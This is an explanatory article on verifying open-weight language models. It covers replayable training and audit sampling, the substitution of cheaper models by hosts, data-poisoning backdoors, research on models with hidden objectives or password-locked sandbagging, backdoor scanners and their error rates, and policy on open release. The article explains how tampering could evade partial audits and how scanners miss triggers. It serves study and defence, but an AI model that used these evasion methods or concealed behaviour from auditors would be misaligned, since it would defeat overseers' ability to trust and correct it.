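Making training exactly repeatable slowed it by a factor of 5.2. On the same six machines, Gensyn's system processed 217,500 tokens per second, compared with about 1,136,000 for a version written in PyTorch, the standard training software. Adding a hash at every step, as in the actual run, reduced Gensyn's rate to 169,400, about 6.7 times slower than the PyTorch version. Gensyn expects to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by moving that work onto the GPUs. Partly because training this way was expensive, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2's similarly sized OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of tests where OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9.

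All these figures come from Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in them. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network with its own crypto token and a trading app that charges fees, both built around the promise of verifiable AI. RepOps is proprietary, so auditors who use Gensyn's tools to check its model still partly depend on the company. As of early October 2026, no outsider appears to have published a check of the run. A published hash is only a commitment until somebody replays the steps behind it, although Donaghy and colleagues write that the single hash at the end of the run "definitively proves" the model was trained as declared. The hash also covers only pretraining. Fine-tuning Open-1B creates new weights that the record doesn't describe, and nearly all chatbots are fine-tuned before release.

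Still, this is an exception to the rule that nobody can rebuild a language model and compare the result with the original. Zingg and colleagues accept that verifiable training has worked at this size, but they say it is not yet efficient enough for frontier models and requires a lot of computing power from whoever does the checking.

### How many steps auditors have to check

Replaying all of Open-1B's training would take about as much computation as the original run, or roughly three and a half years on a single H100. Gensyn therefore proposes dividing the work among many auditors, each of whom certifies a few steps. It compares this to open-source software, where a user may verify one module or function. The OpenSSL case raises the question of what happens if volunteers certify only some of the steps.

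Suppose a developer tampers with $k$ steps and auditors replay a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of them all. The chance that they catch at least one bad step is about

$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

| Steps altered | 1% audited | 10% audited | 50% audited | 90% audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| **10** | 10% | 65% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| **100** | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

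Random audits are good at finding widespread cheating but bad at finding a single altered step. Auditing 10% of Open-1B's run would take about 8,100 replays, and a single altered step would still go undetected nine times out of ten. Auditors would have to replay 99% of the run to have a 99% chance of catching it.

A dishonest developer could tamper with a model in a single training step. It could train another model in secret and swap in that model's weights at, say, step 40,000. All the later steps would follow correctly from the swapped weights, so every replay would match except that one. More discreetly, the developer could add undeclared text to one batch. For most of the run, a batch held 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens each, which is plenty of space for the few documents that a backdoor may need.

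Volunteers would also duplicate one another's work. If each auditor picked a step at random without consulting the others, 80,957 audits would cover only about 63% of the steps. Somebody has to keep a register of which steps still need auditing. People who haven't replayed any steps have to trust that the register is accurate and that the auditors in it are real and independent of the developer. A few universities that each took responsibility for a block of steps would probably be more convincing than thousands of anonymous accounts.

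Partial audits are more useful as a deterrent than as a guarantee. A one-in-ten risk of exposure is much higher than the risk for the developer of an ordinary open model, and a failed replay would be hard to excuse. The developer could not blame the failure on text that a stranger had planted on the web, because text from the declared dataset would replay correctly. Replay therefore makes outsiders more likely both to notice a problem and to be able to show who was responsible.

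*Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training*, an undated proposal, suggests using the PCP theorem to make sampling more effective. This result from theoretical computer science shows how to rewrite a proof so that a checker who reads only a few random places will probably notice if it is false. The rewriting spreads any error across the whole proof. An ordinary training log doesn't have this property, since one swapped set of weights causes an error in only one step. The developer would first have to encode the run cryptographically, which brings back the computational burden of zero-knowledge proofs.

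### What a perfect audit leaves unknown

If auditors replayed every step of Open-1B and every hash matched, they would know that the declared data and recipe produced the weights. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove a model's biases, but they go too far in saying that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Knowing which documents the model was exposed to does not establish which biases it may have, especially when the collection contains 332 million documents and reading one a minute, day and night, would take more than 600 years.

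Gensyn did not closely inspect the data used to train Open-1B. It combined four public collections, relied mainly on their creators' filtering, and added three simple filters of its own. If an outsider had planted a backdoor in one of those collections, Open-1B could have learned it, and a perfect audit would still confirm that the training had gone as declared.

The weights also do not show what the model learned from which documents. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), notes that a model's weights do not by default link back to its training data. Exact replay might help, because researchers who suspect certain documents could return to a checkpoint, remove those documents from the training data and continue training, knowing that any change in the weights came from the removal and not from rounding. However, they would need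 to suspect particular documents first, and the retraining would take a good deal of computing time.

Training data written by other models adds a further uncertainty. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on another model's output can inherit traits from it. Other models wrote much of the mathematics and coding material used in the later stages of NVIDIA's Nemotron training. A developer can publish all of this data, and auditors can confirm that the model learned from it, without anyone knowing which traits the model inherited.

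Zingg and colleagues also suggest a way to limit what a dishonest developer can do with its own dataset. The developer would publish a hash of a large collection, and a public source of random numbers would then choose which parts to use and in what order. Since the developer couldn't be sure that a particular planted document would be selected, it would have to plant more of them, which might make them easier to find. Zingg and colleagues say the idea needs more research. It would also require some proof that the developer really trained on the selected data.

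### From the published weights to the answer

Checking the weights is easy for someone who downloads them. The developer publishes a hash of the file, and the user's computer calculates the hash of the downloaded copy. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the file in transit. Zingg and colleagues describe an attacker who puts a poisoned copy of a popular model on a website that looks like the real one, and point out that not all users know about hashes or check them habitually. The published hash also has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, since a fake website can display a hash that matches the poisoned copy.

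Most people never handle the file, because they use a model that runs on somebody else's computers. Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model. Competition among hosts tends to lower prices, but it also gives them a reason to cut costs by secretly running a smaller or compressed version. Users of closed models run the same risk, and Zingg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Will Cai and others on auditing such substitutions. Providers can also switch models openly and honestly. Donaghy and colleagues refer to an Anthropic help page that explains why Claude switched models during a conversation with Fable 5, one of the company's models. Users generally learn about a switch only if the provider tells them.

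Customers can test a service by sending it questions and checking the answers. If the model is open-weight, they can compare the answers with those from a copy they run themselves, but for a closed model they can compare them only with earlier answers and published scores. Testing should expose a much weaker substitute model fairly quickly. A slightly compressed version is harder to detect, because models choose their words partly at random and honest hosts with different chips get slightly different results. A host could also recognise a well-known test and send those questions to the real model.

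Exact repetition would remove much of this doubt. Ortega, Decker and Boneville of Gensyn present software meant to let a customer rerun a host's job and get the identical result, and they say it supports more than 40 open models. Rerunning every answer would defeat the purpose of paying a host, but random checks work well against a host that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because it has to do so often. If it cheats on one answer in ten, a customer who rechecks 50 random answers has a 99.5% chance of catching it. A host that tampers with a single answer to harm a particular person would probably go undetected, as would a developer who alters one training step.

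For customers without the hardware or the weights, the host could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by network layer. The host commits to its weights in advance, and each layer's proof shows that the layer used those weights and passed its result on correctly. Checking the whole chain takes about 22 milliseconds for a model with 12 layers, half as many as Open-1B. Producing the proofs is much more work, but several machines can prove different layers at the same time.

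Attested hardware can be used to serve models as well as train them. The chip would sign a measurement of the software and weights on the server, and the customer's device would check the signature before sending anything. Customers would have to trust the chip maker, just as they do with attested training. The measurement has to cover more than the weights, because a host can change the model's answers without altering the weights by adding hidden instructions to every customer's input.

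For an open-weight model, a customer can compare the attested weights with the published file. For a closed model, which has no published file, a proof or an attestation could show customers that they are getting the same weights as last month, or the same ones an outside auditor examined, but they would still depend on the developer or the auditor to tell them what those weights do.

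## Hidden behaviour in models that anyone can inspect

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model, checks the hash and runs the model on its own machines is using the same file that any researcher can study. The argument for open release assumes that such study reveals serious faults.

The hardest faults to find are *backdoors*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a single word, a grammatical pattern or a style of writing. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so the hospital could use it for years and never see the fault.

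### How few documents a backdoor needs

A stranger can plant a backdoor in a model by posting text on the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model this would be an enormous amount of text, which suggested that large models were fairly safe.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data hardly matters. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models are normally trained on more text, and the largest here was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents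 into each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-weight models. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000 when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

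These experiments do not show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

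A few hundred poisoned documents are very hard to find in published data, though. If Open-1B's training collection contained 250, or one in every 1.3 million documents, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. Software can search much faster, but someone has to specify what it should look for. A filter could spot gibberish, but poisoned text written as plausible prose would look like the rest of the web. Zingg and colleagues also cite work showing that the poisoned text does not have to appear verbatim in the dataset.

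Published data is more useful to someone who already has something specific to search for, such as a phrase that seems to make the model behave strangely.

### What "undetectable" means in the theory

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a good enough inspection must eventually find hidden behaviour. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model on its own past cases, but it has almost no chance of coming across one of the altered applications.

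The authors define two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if nobody who can only submit inputs and read outputs can tell the model from an honest one. It is *white-box undetectable* if this remains true for someone who has all the weights. Roughly, if $h$ is an honest model, $\tilde{h}$ the one with the backdoor and $D$ any test that gives 1 as an alarm, then

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right| \approx 0.$$

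The test may flag a model with hidden behaviour, but it flags models without any just as often. The definition covers only *efficient* tests, whose running time stays practical as the model grows. An inspector with unlimited time could do better, but real inspectors have limited time.

The black-box result applies to any *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". It assumes only that one-way functions exist, a minimal assumption in cryptography. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor is not designed to escape white-box inspection, so someone who reads the weights might notice it.

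The white-box result is more troubling for supporters of openness, but it covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two types of network with a single hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the second. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption also used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA. In both cases the dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof of provenance would therefore not expose the backdoor unless it also showed that the random numbers had not been tampered with.

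A large language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. The original paper calls its white-box result a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive ordinary training. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later theorists extended the result to some language models, but only with much heavier cryptographic assumptions. These results mean that, if their assumptions hold, nobody can build a practical scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. They are not evidence that anyone has released a model with such a backdoor.

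Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for defences that do not depend on detection. The bank could run the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the answers so that a tiny alteration no longer changes the outcome. The bank would need to know roughly how large the alterations can be, and an attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can make larger ones.

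*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, which include most of those in the research on language models. For such an attack to work, the model has to learn from the examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the same rule. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the defence succeeded or failed together.

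Kaneko stresses that reconstructing the rule is different from discovering that a backdoor exists. To reconstruct the rule, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which usually come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from the investigation of an incident. His result therefore mainly helps people who already know that something is wrong.

### Looking for a fault that someone planted

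Researchers measure how well inspection works by hiding a fault in a model and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise of this kind, which Samuel Marks and others published in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The organisers trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process instead of doing what its users wanted, and to conceal this. Four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model without knowing the fault, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

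*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise that had worse results. It studied *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals its true abilities during a test. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging and which were harmless.

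In the first phase, the investigators spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. Internal activity gave better evidence than the answers, but the distracting habits caused false alarms there too.

In the second phase the investigators could also train the models, and they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer from a test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This suggests that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, at least when the developer has installed it with a password. Anyone can train an open-weight model this way without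 first establishing whether it is sandbagging, while customers of a closed model can do so only if the company offers fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of investigators and ten models, counting a practice round, so they could not give reliable error rates.

AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is positive about everything that researchers from Anthropic show it. The team then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

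| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that gets the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus an attempt to steer the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

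The best tools were black-box tools, which do not look inside the model. White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but slightly reduced success on the models with the strongest training against confession. In one set of runs, a white-box tool for reading internal activity raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, while two of the black-box tools reached 15. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that was so positive towards Anthropic's researchers.

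Open weights can still help with this work. The tools called "black-box" here do not examine the model's internals, but some of them need control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A company that runs a closed model can refuse to give customers that control, while anyone who has a model's weights already has it.

The agents also failed to use some of the evidence they found. When they investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool showed internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Better investigators might therefore learn more from the same access.

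On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. The investigators also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model does not know that, and AuditBench does not measure how often the agent would report hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

It is also unclear how well planted faults represent real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually. But installing a fault can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that some published test models lost part of their general ability when researchers installed the fault, and that one common tool for reading internal activity worked better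 on models that had stayed closer to the original. An undamaged commercial model could therefore be harder or easier to inspect than the benchmarks suggest.

### Scanners for open weights

An audit that takes weeks is impractical for the two million models on Hugging Face, so several groups have built scanners that check models for backdoors automatically. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for open-weight models that makes no assumptions about the trigger or what the backdoor does. It looks for three signs that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, then tries to recover the trigger.

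Microsoft's researchers tested the scanner on versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. AI News reports that it caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code when triggered. But 13 clean models is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

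The Microsoft scanner first has the model generate text freely, and relies on the output containing memorised fragments of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A method that works well for a fixed phrase may therefore work poorly when the trigger is a subject or a tone.

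*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It flagged every backdoor in the experiments, but in one run it also flagged two of six clean models. The researchers had trained those two more gently than the clean models they used to set the alarm level. When they corrected for the size of the changes, the false alarms disappeared and the detector still caught every backdoor. The original false-alarm rate was accurate for only one way of training a model, which matters for an auditor who receives models from strangers.

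Some scanners work without access to a model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared sending a model the same prompt repeatedly with feeding each of its answers back in as the next prompt.

| Scanner | Needs the weights? | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | 36 of 41 models (fixed outputs) | 0 of 13 models |
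| Detector for fine-tuned weights | Yes | All models with backdoors | 2 of 6 models, then 0 of 6 after correction |
| Repeating the same prompt | No | 0.83% of attempts | 0% of attempts |
| Feeding answers back in | No | 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |

The rates in the last two rows are per attempt, and a tester can make many attempts. If attempts were independent, feeding answers back in 100 times would find a backdoor about 89% of the time and produce at least one false alarm on a clean model about 16% of the time. These figures are rough because success varied widely between models.

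All these results come from backdoors that researchers planted. Yan, Mo and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors can be very accurate on standard benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether they would reliably find real-world backdoors. Zingg and colleagues add that detectors often miss poisoning that has no trigger and affects the model's behaviour more generally.

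### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

Even a good scanner can raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1% of the models on a website have a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 90% of those and 5% of clean models. (The 1% is invented, because nobody knows the real figure.) The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15.$$

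If 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner flags 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 clean models, a flagged model has about a 15% chance of having a backdoor. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate the model, but not to accuse its developer.

A scanner that recovers a backdoor's trigger can provide much stronger evidence than one that only gives a suspicion score, because anyone can then try the trigger and see whether the model misbehaves. A working trigger would confirm that the model has a backdoor, although it would not show who planted it.

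If the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors on the website, only 10 of the 9,415 models that pass have one, so passing lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. But the scanner's makers can know only that it caught 90% of backdoors of the kinds they tested. Suppose that half the backdoors on the website are of a kind that the scanner flags no more often than clean models. A clean scan then lowers the chance only to about 0.6%. If all of them are of that kind, the chance stays at 1%.

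Attackers can influence which of these cases applies. A dishonest developer can run a public scanner too, and is unlikely to release a model that fails it. Scanning should therefore work best against careless attackers and old methods, much as antivirus software does. It would still be useful on a site where most models get no scrutiny.

### Faults in models that companies have released

Outsiders who study released models also find faults unrelated to triggers. Donaghy and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 of political opinions and other ideological biases in open-weight models, including the Chinese models Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM.

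Researchers can test for some hidden behaviours without a model's weights, so the same tests would work on a closed model. They can find a model's political opinions by asking it questions and comparing the answers, and they can look for censorship by asking about events that a government would rather not discuss. To find out whether a model writes worse code when a request touches on a sensitive subject, they can give it the same programming task with and without the sensitive detail.

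Open weights make the results of such tests more reliable. A chatbot on a company's website may have a filter in front of it, and the company may change the model between tests. Researchers who run their own copy know that a refusal came from the model, and others can repeat the test on exactly the same version. The weights matter more when researchers want to know what inside the model produces a bias, and the training data matters more when they want to know where the bias came from. The researchers who studied demographic bias in clinical uses of Ai2's Olmo had access to both the weights and the training data.

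Donaghy and colleagues warn that ordinary biases can also stay hidden for a long time, because some are hard or even impossible to detect until somebody examines the particular subject they affect. A city that wants to use an open-weight model to compare bids for a building contract would need to test it on bids, because dozens of published studies of the model's political opinions might not reveal that it prefers suppliers from one country.

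## Public release compared with access for chosen auditors

A hospital that checks a model's hash, or a city that tests a model on its own bids, is protecting itself from a system it has chosen to use, but models can also harm people who never chose them. For example, people have adapted some open-weight image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes vast amounts of this material from the previous two years and several incidents that clearly harmed the victims. Inspecting the models for backdoors would not have helped, because they had no hidden fault and did what their users asked.

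A developer can be entirely honest about a model and still make other people less safe by releasing it. Critics of open release conclude that trust in a model has to take into account everyone it can affect, most of whom will never look at its weights. A developer can instead keep the weights private and let selected outsiders inspect the model.

### Why a release is permanent

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban customers or withdraw it. People who have already downloaded the file can keep it and pass it on even if the website deletes its copy, and a licence that forbids harmful uses does little to stop someone who ignores it.

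Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of the weights can adjust them to undo that training. The information needed to answer those requests usually remains in the model, so removing the refusals takes far less work than training a model from scratch.

Users can even weaken these safeguards by accident. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can do so. They also report that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

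Once one skilled person removes an open model's safeguards and shares the result, anyone can download it. According to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Fewer people can run the largest models, which need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect most of the misuse risk from those models to come from well-resourced groups.

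Closed models are not secure either. People regularly get around their safeguards, and fine-tuning gives them another way to do so when a company offers it to customers. A fair comparison with open release has to count these weaknesses.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues proposed making that comparison in terms of *marginal risk*, the additional risk that an open model creates compared with what people can already use, such as web search, older software or closed models. For instance, an open model adds little risk by repeating information about a disease from Wikipedia, even if the answer looks alarming in a test.

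Their test has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

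When they applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six were not enough by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images. People could already fake such pictures with Photoshop, but an adapted model lets someone with no skill fake pictures of a particular person. Developers cannot enforce restrictions on open image models, many of which run on a phone or laptop. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

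The conclusion about security flaws dates from February 2024 and needs checking again. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

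Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not include a comparison of the risk with the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems seize control.

Repeated use of the test can also let risk build up. Each release becomes part of what people can already use, so the next model passes if it adds only a little risk to what came before. If, hypothetically, every release raised the total risk by 5%, each could look acceptable, yet fifteen of them would more than double it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative effect.

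### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models are usually closed, so the marginal risk of an open model depends partly on how far it trails them. The latest general estimate in *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is dated 29 May 2026. It found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Epoch AI compares this gap, 8 points on its capabilities index, to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

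| Measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Open models may be further behind than public tests show. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also cautions that this figure may be too high, because private testers often reach open models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes the gap look wider.

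AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also used simulated company networks, including one with a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. These networks had no active defenders, so success on them does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks to test on.

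The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint evaluation of the next large open model by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, set a new record for open-weight models on offensive hacking tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. AISI had already cautioned that its July figures did not show whether open models would match the April jumps.

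Both supporters and critics of open release can cite a lag of a few months. Supporters can point out that paying customers of closed models already have the same ability. However, those customers use it under monitoring that disappears when the weights are public, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Four months is not long for a hospital or a water company to do that.

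The lag also limits what one cautious developer can achieve. If it withholds a model and a competitor later publishes a similar one, it has only delayed public access to such a model. The delay may still be worthwhile, but only if people use the time.

### Testing what a model could become

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the model's ordinary behaviour and also deliberately fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. The company concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available, whether open or closed, and released it.

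This is a much better test than asking the published version a list of forbidden questions, because other people were certain to modify the model. Tse and colleagues think any assessment of an open-weight release should include such a worst-case test. But Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI relied on its own framework, without external oversight, and compared the model with a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

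Such a comparison can also make a careful developer's results depend on what careless developers have released. Once somebody has published a dangerous model, a company that tests thoroughly can correctly report that its own model adds little risk.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove partly because the model still has the knowledge it is refusing to share. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite several studies from 2025, including *Deep Ignorance* by Kyle O'Brien and others, in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards afterwards. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, and it needs no cooperation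 from the people who download the model.

Filtering training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later, for example through a search tool. Researchers also do not know in detail which documents produce which abilities, so a filter may miss some important ones. Filtering is probably better suited to narrow subjects, such as handling particular pathogens, than to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

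Outsiders can check how well a filter worked most directly if the developer publishes the training data. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that publishing the data and code along with the weights makes a model easier to retrain for harmful purposes.

### Tiers between open and closed

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others could experiment with it in a *sandbox*, an environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

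They want AI safety institutes to lead in setting the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because companies currently make inconsistent decisions. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to makers of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept it closed under extra protections. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on general tests in July 2025. They admit that general scores are not the same as Anthropic's measures of danger, so this does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous. It does show that a decision about one model can leave the public exposed to another.

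The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI has three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after someone modifies the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages, restrict who can use it, or offer it through an API while deciding about the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. The thresholds are lower than for a closed model with the same abilities, because the developer cannot monitor or correct what happens once the weights are public.

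Developers place a model in a zone by considering where people might run it, who might misuse it, what a skilled group could make it do, and how well society could cope with the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor. This is flexible, but two developers could put the same model in different zones, and the authors accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same release. They also say that a model's zone can depend on how resilient the receiving society is. This is hard to apply to a public download, which reaches well-prepared and badly prepared countries on the same day.

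The two proposals differ mainly over the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues require evidence of safety before release and want outside bodies to define it. Tse and colleagues weigh the added risk against the added benefit and leave more of the decision to developers, one of which helped write the framework. Their example of good practice also comes from Z.AI. By its own account, the company cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

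Both proposals let approved users download the model's weights, which can then leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1, from March 2023, as evidence that restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. If 100 approved laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights never leave the developer's computers, but the developer can shut the sandbox down.

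### What auditors can do without publication

An auditor who can only send questions to a model may miss abilities that the questions did not bring out. With white-box access, an auditor can also train a copy to stop refusing, calculate which changes to an input would most affect the answer, and examine the model's internal activity. Tse and colleagues call for full white-box access in audits of open-weight models, citing *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others.

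The experiments on planted faults suggest that retraining a model helps an auditor more than reading its internal activity does. A company can let auditors do both on its own machines without releasing the weights to the public.

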